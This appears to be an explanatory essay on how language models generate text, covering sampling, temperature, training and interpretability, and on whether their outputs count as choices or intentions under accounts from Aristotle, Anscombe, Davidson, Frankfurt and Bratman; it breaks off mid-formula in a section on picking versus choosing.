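# Whether language model outputs reflect choices, and what that means for attributing intent

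## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to finish a rhyming couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model added the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which ends on a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits the mention of a carrot.

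People disagree about whether anything chose the words a language model produces. Many infer that a system that only predicts the next piece of text cannot choose, pursue goals or mean anything by what it produces. Others reply that this describes the last step but leaves open what leads up to it. Courts also need some answer when a machine produces the text, because copyright depends on whether a text reflects an author's creative choices and fraud depends on what somebody intended. Most of the arguments depend on details of how the model works.

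### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each one has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, says this list usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The number of candidates at each step is therefore finite, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of twenty tokens.

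One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. Each token becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and other layers process the information at each position separately. At the end the network compares the vector at the last position, $h$, with a learned vector $w_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and so gives each token a score:

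$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is a learned constant for that token. The word "rabbit" gets a high score after one text and a low score after another because $h$ changes with the text, while $w_i$ and $b_i$ are fixed after training.

The network stores intermediate results for every position, and attention lets later positions draw on these results as well as on the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count the resulting links between positions in the openly available model Llama 3 70B. A prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. So a result that the network computes at the end of the carrot line can, in principle, affect the end of the next line without appearing in the text.

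A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user controls. Suppose, with invented scores, that only three tokens were possible after "like a starving": "rabbit" with a score of 2, "wolf" with 1 and "horse" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between them.

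| Setting | "rabbit" (score 2) | "wolf" (score 1) | "horse" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) The order of the candidates is the same at every temperature, but a lower temperature increases the advantage of a higher score. A candidate that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

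### From probabilities to a token

The network's computation for this step ends with the scores. A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one token. It ordinarily draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains that number. At temperature 1, the range for "rabbit" is 0 to 0.67, for "wolf" 0.67 to 0.91, and for "horse" 0.91 to 1, so a draw of 0.75 yields "wolf". At temperature 0.5, the range for "rabbit" extends to 0.87, so the same draw yields "rabbit".

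The randomness is limited because the forward pass involves no random draw and a pseudo-random generator is itself a deterministic program. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same input, settings and starting seed, and if the arithmetic also matches.

Developers often exclude some tokens before one is drawn, because even a small chance of an implausible token at each step becomes large over a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if the chance is 3 percent, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain an implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Other rules, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy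 Research* (2026) lists among the standard methods, allow only tokens that keep the output valid in some formal language, so that a program can read it.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. This can miss the most probable text. If the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, the pair has probability 0.18. Another first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding rules out that pair at the first step. Commercial services usually offer greedy decoding as "temperature zero", though the output can still vary. Servers process many users' requests together, and how they group the requests can slightly change the rounding of the arithmetic, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked.

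However the sampler picks a token, the token is added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. This basic loop doesn't change earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues used greedy decoding for the couplet, so "rabbit" didn't come from a random draw. Philosophers dispute whether a random draw could ever amount to choosing.

### Pretraining and post-training

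Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, in two main stages. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which developers run the network on web pages, books, articles and code that often amount to trillions of words. At each position the network computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. With the three scores above, the penalty would be 0.41 if the text continued with "rabbit" and 2.41 if it continued with "horse".

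In this stage, the network's own predictions are never added to its input. If it gives "wolf" the highest probability where the human author wrote "rabbit", the next prediction still starts from "rabbit". This method is called teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes it as the method developers use in practice. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that it must be distinguished from generation, where the input includes tokens the model itself produced, including any errors. People use "next-token prediction" for both, but the two can fail in different ways.

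Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that to continue some stories well, a model has to represent what the characters want and believe. In their example, a story that a base model completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes her a lukewarm reference.

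Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on curated examples of requests and good answers, where it still learns to predict a given text. The model then generates whole answers, which people or an automatic scoring procedure judge, and reinforcement learning makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. No human text supplies the correct next token at this stage, so a word near the start of an answer becomes more probable if the answers it leads to tend to score well, regardless of how a human writer would have continued. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both remain central. OpenAI, for example, describes its GPT-6 Astra model as built on advances in both, along with alignment research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

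Researchers have not settled how much post-training adds to a model's abilities. A common view is that it mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. Marks and colleagues cite one finding that supports this view, that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, and one that counts against it, that small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to gain new abilities.

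### Written reasoning and tools

The leading systems of 2026 commonly generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, discusses cases in which the model reasons in its chain of thought about how its work will be graded. The model generates this reasoning one token at a time, in the same loop as any other text, and the reasoning then becomes part of the input for the answer. The model can therefore work on a problem too long for one forward pass over thousands of passes.

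The reasoning in two runs can differ because the sampler draws different tokens, and the texts diverge from there. Hydari and Iqbal warn against concluding from this that the network explores random paths internally. Some products do explore by generating several answers and ranking them, but they use extra programs around the network to do it.

Tools let a model's output cause actions outside the text. The model produces text in a fixed format, a program reads it as a command and carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support system handles a dispute over a refund. One run produces a command to look up the order, while another produces a command to pass the case to a human. A difference of a few tokens therefore changes how the customer's case is handled.

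### Looking inside the network

Researchers also study what happens before the model produces probabilities. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while processing a token, and the vector $h$ is made up of them. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that corresponds to an identifiable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the state of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

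A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations during a run, for example by suppressing one feature and adding another, to see whether the output changes.

An intervention can show more than a probe because a model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe may recover from the activations that the subject is plural, but the model could still get the verb right without using that information. When researchers erased grammatical number from a model's activations, its verbs stopped agreeing reliably with their subjects, which is evidence that the model had been using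 it.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a question of fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the output became "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that appeared nowhere in the text. Interventions also have limits, because researchers label features by judgment and some features must be changed by unnaturally large amounts before the output changes. The team's method for finding candidate features gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

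### Four candidates for the chooser

Suppose a chatbot, running at temperature 1 with the invented scores, draws 0.75 and answers with "a starving wolf". If the wolf was a choice, one could attribute it to at least four things.

The network gave "wolf" a probability of 0.24 and "rabbit" a higher one. "The network" can mean the weights, which serve many conversations at once, or the weights together with one particular text. The difference shows up in behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that separate instances of one model tend to express similar beliefs, but that an instance's own earlier statements generally predict its answers better than another instance's statements do. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the weights or the hardware.

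The sampler determined whether the output was "wolf" or "rabbit". It is a short piece of code that takes a list of probabilities and a pseudo-random number and does not use the meanings of the tokens.

Marks and colleagues compare the assistant, the "I" of the reply, to a character in a story that the network generates, as distinct from the network as a character is from an author. They leave open where any pursuit of goals would be located. The network might have its own aims and only play the assistant, or it might be a neutral engine, with any goals belonging to the character. Philosophers also disagree about whether characters have minds. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the position of Jonathan Birch, who regards them as projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may take turns producing a single conversation.

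The product a company deploys consists of one or more networks, the sampler and its settings, standing instructions, filters and tools. People at the company decided on most of these, including how often the sampler picks less likely words. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a product can also switch from one network to another in the middle of a conversation, while the user goes on talking to what looks like the same assistant.

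## What "next-token prediction" settles and what it leaves open

Many people reason that a language model only predicts the next token, so it chooses nothing. Shanahan (2022) gave a careful version of the premise in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argued that a bare model, without the rest of the chatbot, "just models what words are likely to follow from what other words", and that its internal mechanisms therefore cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. His argument was about knowledge and belief, but it extends easily to choice, since a writer must register that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" to choose it for that reason.

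"Only predicts the next token" can be a claim about a language model's output, training or mechanism. Nearly all current chatbots produce text one token at a time, each from a list of probabilities. Base models are trained by adjusting their weights to make the actual next token in existing texts more probable. The claim about mechanism is that the network computes only which words usually follow which. Only this last claim would count directly against choice, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

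### The output: any writer fits the format

The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds wherever the texts come from. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that for every distribution over texts, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. For example, if a poet writes each possible couplet with some probability, then each of her words also has a probability given the words before it. A machine that drew words with those probabilities would write the same couplets as often as she does, even if she always started from the rhyme and worked backwards.

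A small example shows how much this hides. Suppose a planner writes texts of two words and settles on the last word first: "rabbit" with probability 0.6 or "habit" with probability 0.4. It then picks the word that goes before. If the last word is "rabbit", it writes "like" with probability 0.9, and if the last word is "habit", with probability 0.2. Otherwise it writes "a". The overall probability of "like" is

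$$p(\text{like}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

and the probability that a text ends in "rabbit", given that it starts with "like", is

$$p(\text{rabbit} \mid \text{like}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

The same calculation gives "rabbit" a probability of about 0.16 after "a". An improviser that stores only these three numbers writes "like" with probability 0.62 and computes nothing about the last word until it gets there.

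| Text | Planner | Improviser |
|---|---|---|
| like rabbit | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.62 × 0.87 = 0.54 |
| like habit | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.62 × 0.13 = 0.08 |
| a rabbit | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.38 × 0.16 = 0.06 |
| a habit | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.38 × 0.84 = 0.32 |

A reader could collect a million texts from each writer and still not know which one planned. An experimenter can tell them apart only by intervening, for example by forcing the first word to be "like", whatever the writer was about to put. The planner has already settled on its ending and still writes "rabbit" 60 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the improviser.

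A language model can't copy this planner exactly. Its forward pass contains no random draw, so given the same text, it can't internally select "rabbit" in only six runs out of ten. But it could activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the line begins, and those features could change the probability of "like". Researchers have tested for this by altering the features and have found such cases in rhyming couplets.

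Three numbers covered everything the improviser could write, but real texts have far too many possible contexts for a network to store a separate probability for each. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't literally work this way, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A real network has to compute its probabilities, and the chain rule doesn't specify how.

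Some critics object that small chances of error at each token add up over a long text, so any long plan would seem bound to fail. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a failure to carry out a plan, and that the model may still have learned a good one. If it has, a program that catches the model's errors and backtracks could still recover the plan.

### The training: why prediction may produce beliefs and plans

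Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring how a model works from how it was trained. Someone commits it by arguing that because developers pretrain models to reduce prediction error, the models only predict tokens and so can't reason. This argument ignores post-training, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, apply the second point to belief. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns. Her beliefs about how firms will perform help her maximise profit, so the fact that she maximises profit doesn't show that she lacks beliefs. Likewise, in decision theory, an agent that cares only about utility still needs probabilities to work out which act is expected to bring the most of it. Keeping track of what is true could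 help a model predict text in the same way, because much of what people write depends on what is true.

They don't conclude that models have beliefs. Biologists and philosophers have described conditions in which natural selection favours inaccurate beliefs, or favours creatures that respond in a fixed way and form no beliefs at all. They argue that whether text prediction is more like investing or more like those cases is largely an empirical question. Their own experiments show how hard it is to answer. They trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b. A probe on the last layer correctly classified 83 percent of a set of scientific statements, but only 41 percent of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. The probes had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in their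 training sentences.

Even a successful probe would not by itself show that a model has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes carrying information from believing, because a belief is the kind of state that is correct only if it is true. Shanahan compared language models to an encyclopedia, which contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda without knowing it. The published version of *Still No Lie Detector* (2024) responds that tracking the truth counts as belief if it guides action. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They allow that perhaps no current model meets them. The encyclopedia fails the use condition because nothing in it acts on the entry about Burundi.

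A similar argument applies to plans. If the training data consists of the planner's two-word texts, a model that can't predict how a text will end gives "like" a probability of 0.62, and its penalty when "like" comes next is 0.48. If something earlier makes it nearly certain that the text will end in "rabbit", a model that infers this can give "like" a probability of 0.9, which cuts the penalty to 0.11. Human writers plan, so a model can predict their early words better by anticipating their later ones.

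Training also affects early computation more directly, because later predictions draw on earlier activations. The penalty on "rabbit" therefore changes how the network processes the line before. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses such effects to explain why transformers learn features that don't help with the immediate next token. Storing a result early for later use is called pre-caching. The stored result may have no influence on the words in between, so pre-caching alone isn't a plan in the fuller sense.

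*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, for recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer), minimising the next-token penalty makes whole runs of tokens hard to distinguish statistically from the training text. This does not require training the network against a test for such differences. The proof counters the objection that training on single tokens can only produce local fluency, but it doesn't show whether a network plans ahead, because systems that plan and systems that improvise can produce the same output.

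*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines an interview in which a physics professor thinks in silence and then answers a student. It argues that a model that could predict a new answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is plausible if the model predicts such answers reliably across many new questions. But the argument supports a conclusion about the model's ability, not its intent, because a model could predict what the professor is trying to explain without trying to explain anything itself.

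### Why the true previous tokens weaken the pressure to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task on which training by next-token prediction fails to teach planning. The task is like finding a route on a map where several roads lead out of one town and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of road segments, the starting town and a destination at the end of one road, and it has to write the towns on the route in order. Only the first step is hard, because the model must find out which road ends at the destination. It could do this easily by working backwards from the destination, since only one segment leads into each town.

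In training, the model receives the correct towns so far, so it can predict every town after the first by finding the segment that starts at the current town, without considering the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first town. This is difficult because its predictions of that town don't improve until it gets every step of the backward search right.

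The researchers trained two transformers, one of them a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a network with a different design, Mamba, on up to 200,000 maps. The models learned the training maps perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than guessing a road at random, choosing correctly about half the time with two roads and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first town, the models nearly always followed that road to its end, wherever it led.

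Two changes to the training showed that the cheat had caused the failure. When the models had to write the path from the destination back to the start, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. When the researchers hid the correct previous towns, so that the models had to predict the whole path from the map, some models learned to solve the easier maps. In most cases, however, this was so hard that the models didn't learn even the training maps.

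Ordinary text can give endings away in the same way. After "His hunger was like a starving", a model can predict "rabbit" without having planned it, because a human writer has already written the words that lead up to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained this way will write dull stories, with arbitrary conflicts and contrived resolutions, but they haven't tested this. The map task is also unusually harsh because it gives no credit for a partly correct search. In ordinary text, a model that has only a vague idea of how a line will end can already predict the words before the ending a little better. The experiments show that next-token training can fail to produce planning where planning is needed, but not that it always does.

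### What reinforcement learning changes

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) contrasts learning from existing documents with reinforcement learning, which rewards sequences that the model itself generated. Suppose developers give a reward of 1 to every two-word text that ends with an animal and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.87 for texts that start with "like", 0.16 for those that start with "a", and 0.60 for all texts. A typical algorithm makes the tokens in above-average texts more probable. "Like" therefore becomes more probable because an animal tends to follow it, although "like" itself receives no reward.

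Reinforcement learning comes closer than anything in pretraining to selecting a word for a reason. But the improviser would also learn to write "like" more often, and it might still have no internal representation of an animal when it did so. Reinforcement learning selects a model's habits for their results, though it takes further evidence to show that the model now represents those results and uses that representation to pick its words.

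Some philosophers think the history matters in itself. On one family of theories, an internal state represents something in the world only if evolution or learning gave it that function. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's doubt that predicting tokens can give a state this function, since success at the task depends only on text. They also report Mollo and Millière's argument in reply that post-training on human preferences can supply it. If Mollo and Millière are right, an argument from next-token prediction may hold for a base model but fail for the chatbot that developers make from it.

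### The mechanism: a job, not a species

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses evolution to explain the difference between what a system was trained to do and how it works. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy uses a brain that evolution optimised for having children. The post also compares this with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but can then add without predicting what the teacher will say.

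The argument doesn't need the comparison with predictive coding, which depends on a theory of the brain. Evolution is enough to show that a system can do things that a description of its training objective leaves out. The blog's language-model example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will end, which is literally a next-token task. They found that the model represents its position in the line along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space and rotates such curves to compare quantities. The description "predicts the next token" would not lead anyone to expect this mechanism.

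A mechanism can be elaborate without making choices, though. A model can count characters to the end of a line without any aim beyond the count. Also, if training a model on prediction doesn't make it a mere predictor, then training it on helpful answers doesn't by itself make it aim to help. Both questions require examining what the trained network does.

### Two sceptical replies

The best-known sceptical argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that a human speaker has something to convey, keeps track of what the listener knows, and relies on common ground that both know they share. Readers are so used to this that they build a picture of a writer's mind even from an anonymous text. They do the same when a model writes the text, so the coherence they find is "in the eye of the beholder". According to the paper, the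 model stitches together forms of words based on how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

Their point about readers holds up well. The two-word texts also support it, because if an improviser can produce whatever a planner produces, a sensible text doesn't prove there was a plan behind it. But Bender and colleagues also claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They infer this claim about mechanism from the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) answers, much as Levinstein and Herrmann do, that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. The experiment in which Claude's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento" also counts against the claim, since the answer depended on an internal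 representation of the state.

This leaves Bender and colleagues' claim about communicative intent. A model could represent Texas, and even what a reader is likely to know, without meaning to tell anyone anything. Post-training weakens the inference from the training data, because people's reactions to whole answers now shape what the model writes. But an answer can please readers without being an attempt to share a thought. For systems that steer a model's output towards a style or topic, they offer a practical test that shifts the question from the network to the people around it by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

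In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically. When ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question, he attributes the variation to the developers' decision to build in random parameters.

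Rehak is right that most of the variation comes from the sampler and the settings people gave it. This defeats the argument that a model chooses because its answers vary, but the case for choice doesn't have to rest on variation. Claude wrote its couplet without a random draw, and a defender of choice would point to whatever made "rabbit" the most probable word after a line about a carrot. Rehak also says that AI systems have no internal representation of the situation. That is an empirical claim, and the evidence against the parrot argument also counts against it. But his demands for consciousness and a purpose of one's own concern what agency is, and neither the output format nor the training objective can show whether they are the right demands.

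### What the phrase does rule out

A model can't take back a token it has produced, so it can only carry out a plan that it holds in its activations or has already written down. The network also assigns probabilities to both "rabbit" and "wolf", and a random draw then selects one. Anyone who says that the network chose "wolf" in particular has to explain what the draw contributed.

Pretraining never rewards a model for bringing anything about, because the model's predictions during pretraining have no effect on the text that follows. A base model may learn to represent what authors and characters intend, but if intent means acting in order to bring something about, this gives little reason to credit the model with an intent of its own. The website If Anyone Builds It argues instead that a good enough predictor would need internal parts that steer, if only to direct its attention to the most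 relevant parts of a problem, but it offers no experiment to support this. Its other example, a chatbot that has begun a dirty joke, depends on post-training. The chatbot may predict that a swear word comes next and still steer to a different punchline, because developers trained it not to swear.

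## What philosophers of action count as a choice or an intention

Philosophers developed their accounts of choice and intention with people in mind. They disagree about basic matters, such as whether someone can act intentionally for no reason, or choose when only one option is really open. A language model could therefore meet the conditions of one account but not those of another.

### Aristotle: choice as deliberate desire

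In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". Someone who wants to be healthy works back from health to something she can do herself, such as taking a walk, and desires to do it because of that reasoning. Aristotle says we wish for health but choose the acts that will make us healthy. A spectator can wish for an athlete to win but can't choose it, because the result doesn't depend on him.

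Aristotle treats choice as narrower than voluntary action. He holds that children, animals and adults acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice involves "a reason and thought".

Thomas Aquinas discussed an objection to this in *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, part of his *Summa Theologica*. Choice means preferring one thing to another, and a sheep seems to do that when it eats one grass and refuses another. Aquinas replied that nature has fixed the sheep's appetite on particular things, while a person's will is fixed only on the good in general. He granted that animals can behave cleverly, but compared them to clocks, whose orderly movements come from the clockmaker's reasoning. The comparison is a good warning against crediting a made thing with its maker's reasons. But it can't show that a made thing has no reasons of its own, since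 Aquinas thought God had made people too.

McGinn, in *Action as Selection*, also describes acting as selecting among alternatives. A person who decides on sushi for dinner has considered and rejected pizza and curry, whereas a car whose weight makes a bridge collapse selects nothing. This account fits deliberate choices well, but people do many things on purpose without reviewing any options. For example, a driver who brakes for a child usually thinks only of braking.

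### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, begins with actions instead of deliberation. She counts an action as intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question people ask each other rather than from mental states and their causes.

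Whether an action is intentional depends on how one describes it. Suppose someone asks a woman why she is sawing a plank, and she answers that she is making a table. The question applies, and her answer gives the intention with which she is sawing. But if she doesn't know that the plank belongs to Smith, she will reject the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" In that case she is sawing the plank intentionally but isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although there is only one plank and one act of sawing.

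A man who is asked why he is doodling and answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, because he allows that he might have had a reason and reports that he had none. So Anscombe counts idle acts as intentional, though Aristotle wouldn't count them as chosen.

Anscombe also separates intentions from predictions, which people can express in the same words. "I am going to fail this exam" is a prediction if the student supports it by saying that she hasn't studied, but it expresses an intention if she explains why failing would be worth her while. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the detective made a mistake in his record, while the shopper made one in his shopping. Since the two lists can have identical wording, one has to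 tell them apart by what each owner would correct when his list and the basket disagree.

According to Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, Anscombe regards an intention as an aspect of the act, not as an earlier event that causes it. If she is right, we won't find an intention by searching for an inner event just before the act.

### Davidson: reasons as causes

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argues that reasons are causes. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason, he argues. Suppose a cook wants to improve a stew and believes that sage will improve it. This desire and belief give him a reason to add sage, but he might add it only because somebody bumped his hand. Davidson concludes that the cook adds sage for that reason only if the desire and belief cause him to.

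Like Anscombe, Davidson holds that whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. He imagines flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. He counts these as one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it wasn't his reason for alerting the prowler.

The difficulty is that a desire and a belief can cause the act they favour in the wrong way. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the pattern of the agent's reasoning. The stampede was not part of the gunman's plan, so this requirement seems to exclude the case.

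Davidson thought the problem was worse when the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused his hold to loosen, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson could say only that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out how.

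One later reply, *On deviant causal chains*, argues that no general criterion is needed, because people can often judge a single case by asking whether the movement would have changed with the reasons. If the climber was letting go on purpose, he would have tightened his grip on suddenly seeing that he would fall too. If his hands had simply given way, seeing this might not have helped. The case is also a reason for caution when someone alters a state inside a system and sees its behaviour change. The experiment may show that the state both favours and causes the behaviour, but the climber's belief and desire also favoured and caused the loosening of his grip, even if he did not loosen it intentionally.

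### Frankfurt: movement under the agent's guidance

Harry Frankfurt objected to causal theories of action in *The Problem of Action* (1978). Butterfill reports in *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* that Frankfurt complained that, on these theories, there is no essential difference between an action itself and something that merely happens to a person, only a difference in what caused them. A woman raising her arm would then have to know what caused the movement in order to know that she is acting, but she seems to know this from what she is doing now.

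Frankfurt looked instead at what happens during the movement. A movement is purposive if its course adjusts to make up for interference, and it is an action if the agent guides these adjustments. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which is purposive, but the person doesn't guide the widening. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. Gravity moves the car, so guidance doesn't require the agent to start the movement.

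Frankfurt's account of action as guided movement sets a low bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a spider that directs its legs to carry it across a table. The spider doesn't need to deliberate or be able to give reasons. Evidence of guidance would therefore show much less than evidence of choice. The account also needs a way to distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it, such as the one that widens the pupil.

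Frankfurt's work on free will addresses the related question of when a desire is really a person's own. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to move him to take it. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he rejects. Greenspan points out that Frankfurt didn't consider free will in this sense necessary for moral responsibility, and thought it was enough that a person does what he wants.

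### Bratman: intentions as parts of plans

Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start. Davidson at first hoped to explain intention through actions and the reasons for them, but he concluded from cases like this that intending is a state in its own right. He came to identify this state with an outright judgement that the action is desirable.

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that this leaves out what intentions are for. People have too little time and attention to decide everything at the moment of acting, so they decide some things in advance and plan around those decisions. A woman who decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday now has to work out how to get to the airport. When a friend invites her to dinner at home on Friday, she can decline without comparing the dinner with the trip, because it conflicts with her plan. She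 also won't reconsider the trip every morning, though she should if somebody cancels the meeting she was flying to.

She can reasonably want both to fly and to have dinner with her friend even if she believes she can't do both, but she can't reasonably intend both. So for Bratman, part of the evidence that a person intends something is what they stop considering. An agent that reconsidered everything at each step might act for good reasons every time and still have no intentions about the future.

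### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition that people choose when their selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences". When their preferences are equal, they only pick. A shopper may choose soup over bread and tomato over chicken, and then face a row of identical cans of tomato soup. She has a reason to take a can but no reason to prefer one can over another.

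Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, points out that such situations are common because the options needn't be exactly alike, as long as the shopper doesn't know or doesn't care how they differ. People often deal with these cases by adopting a rule, such as always taking the can on the left, so even perfectly regular behaviour may be picking. Somebody who watched the shopper take the left-hand can a hundred times might infer that she prefers it, but she adopted the rule because she has no preference.

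A random draw can do the same job as the rule. Suppose a shopper takes can A with probability $p$ and otherwise takes can B, and the cans are worth $u_A$ and $u_B$ to her. The expected value is

$$p\,u_A + (1-p)\,u_B$$

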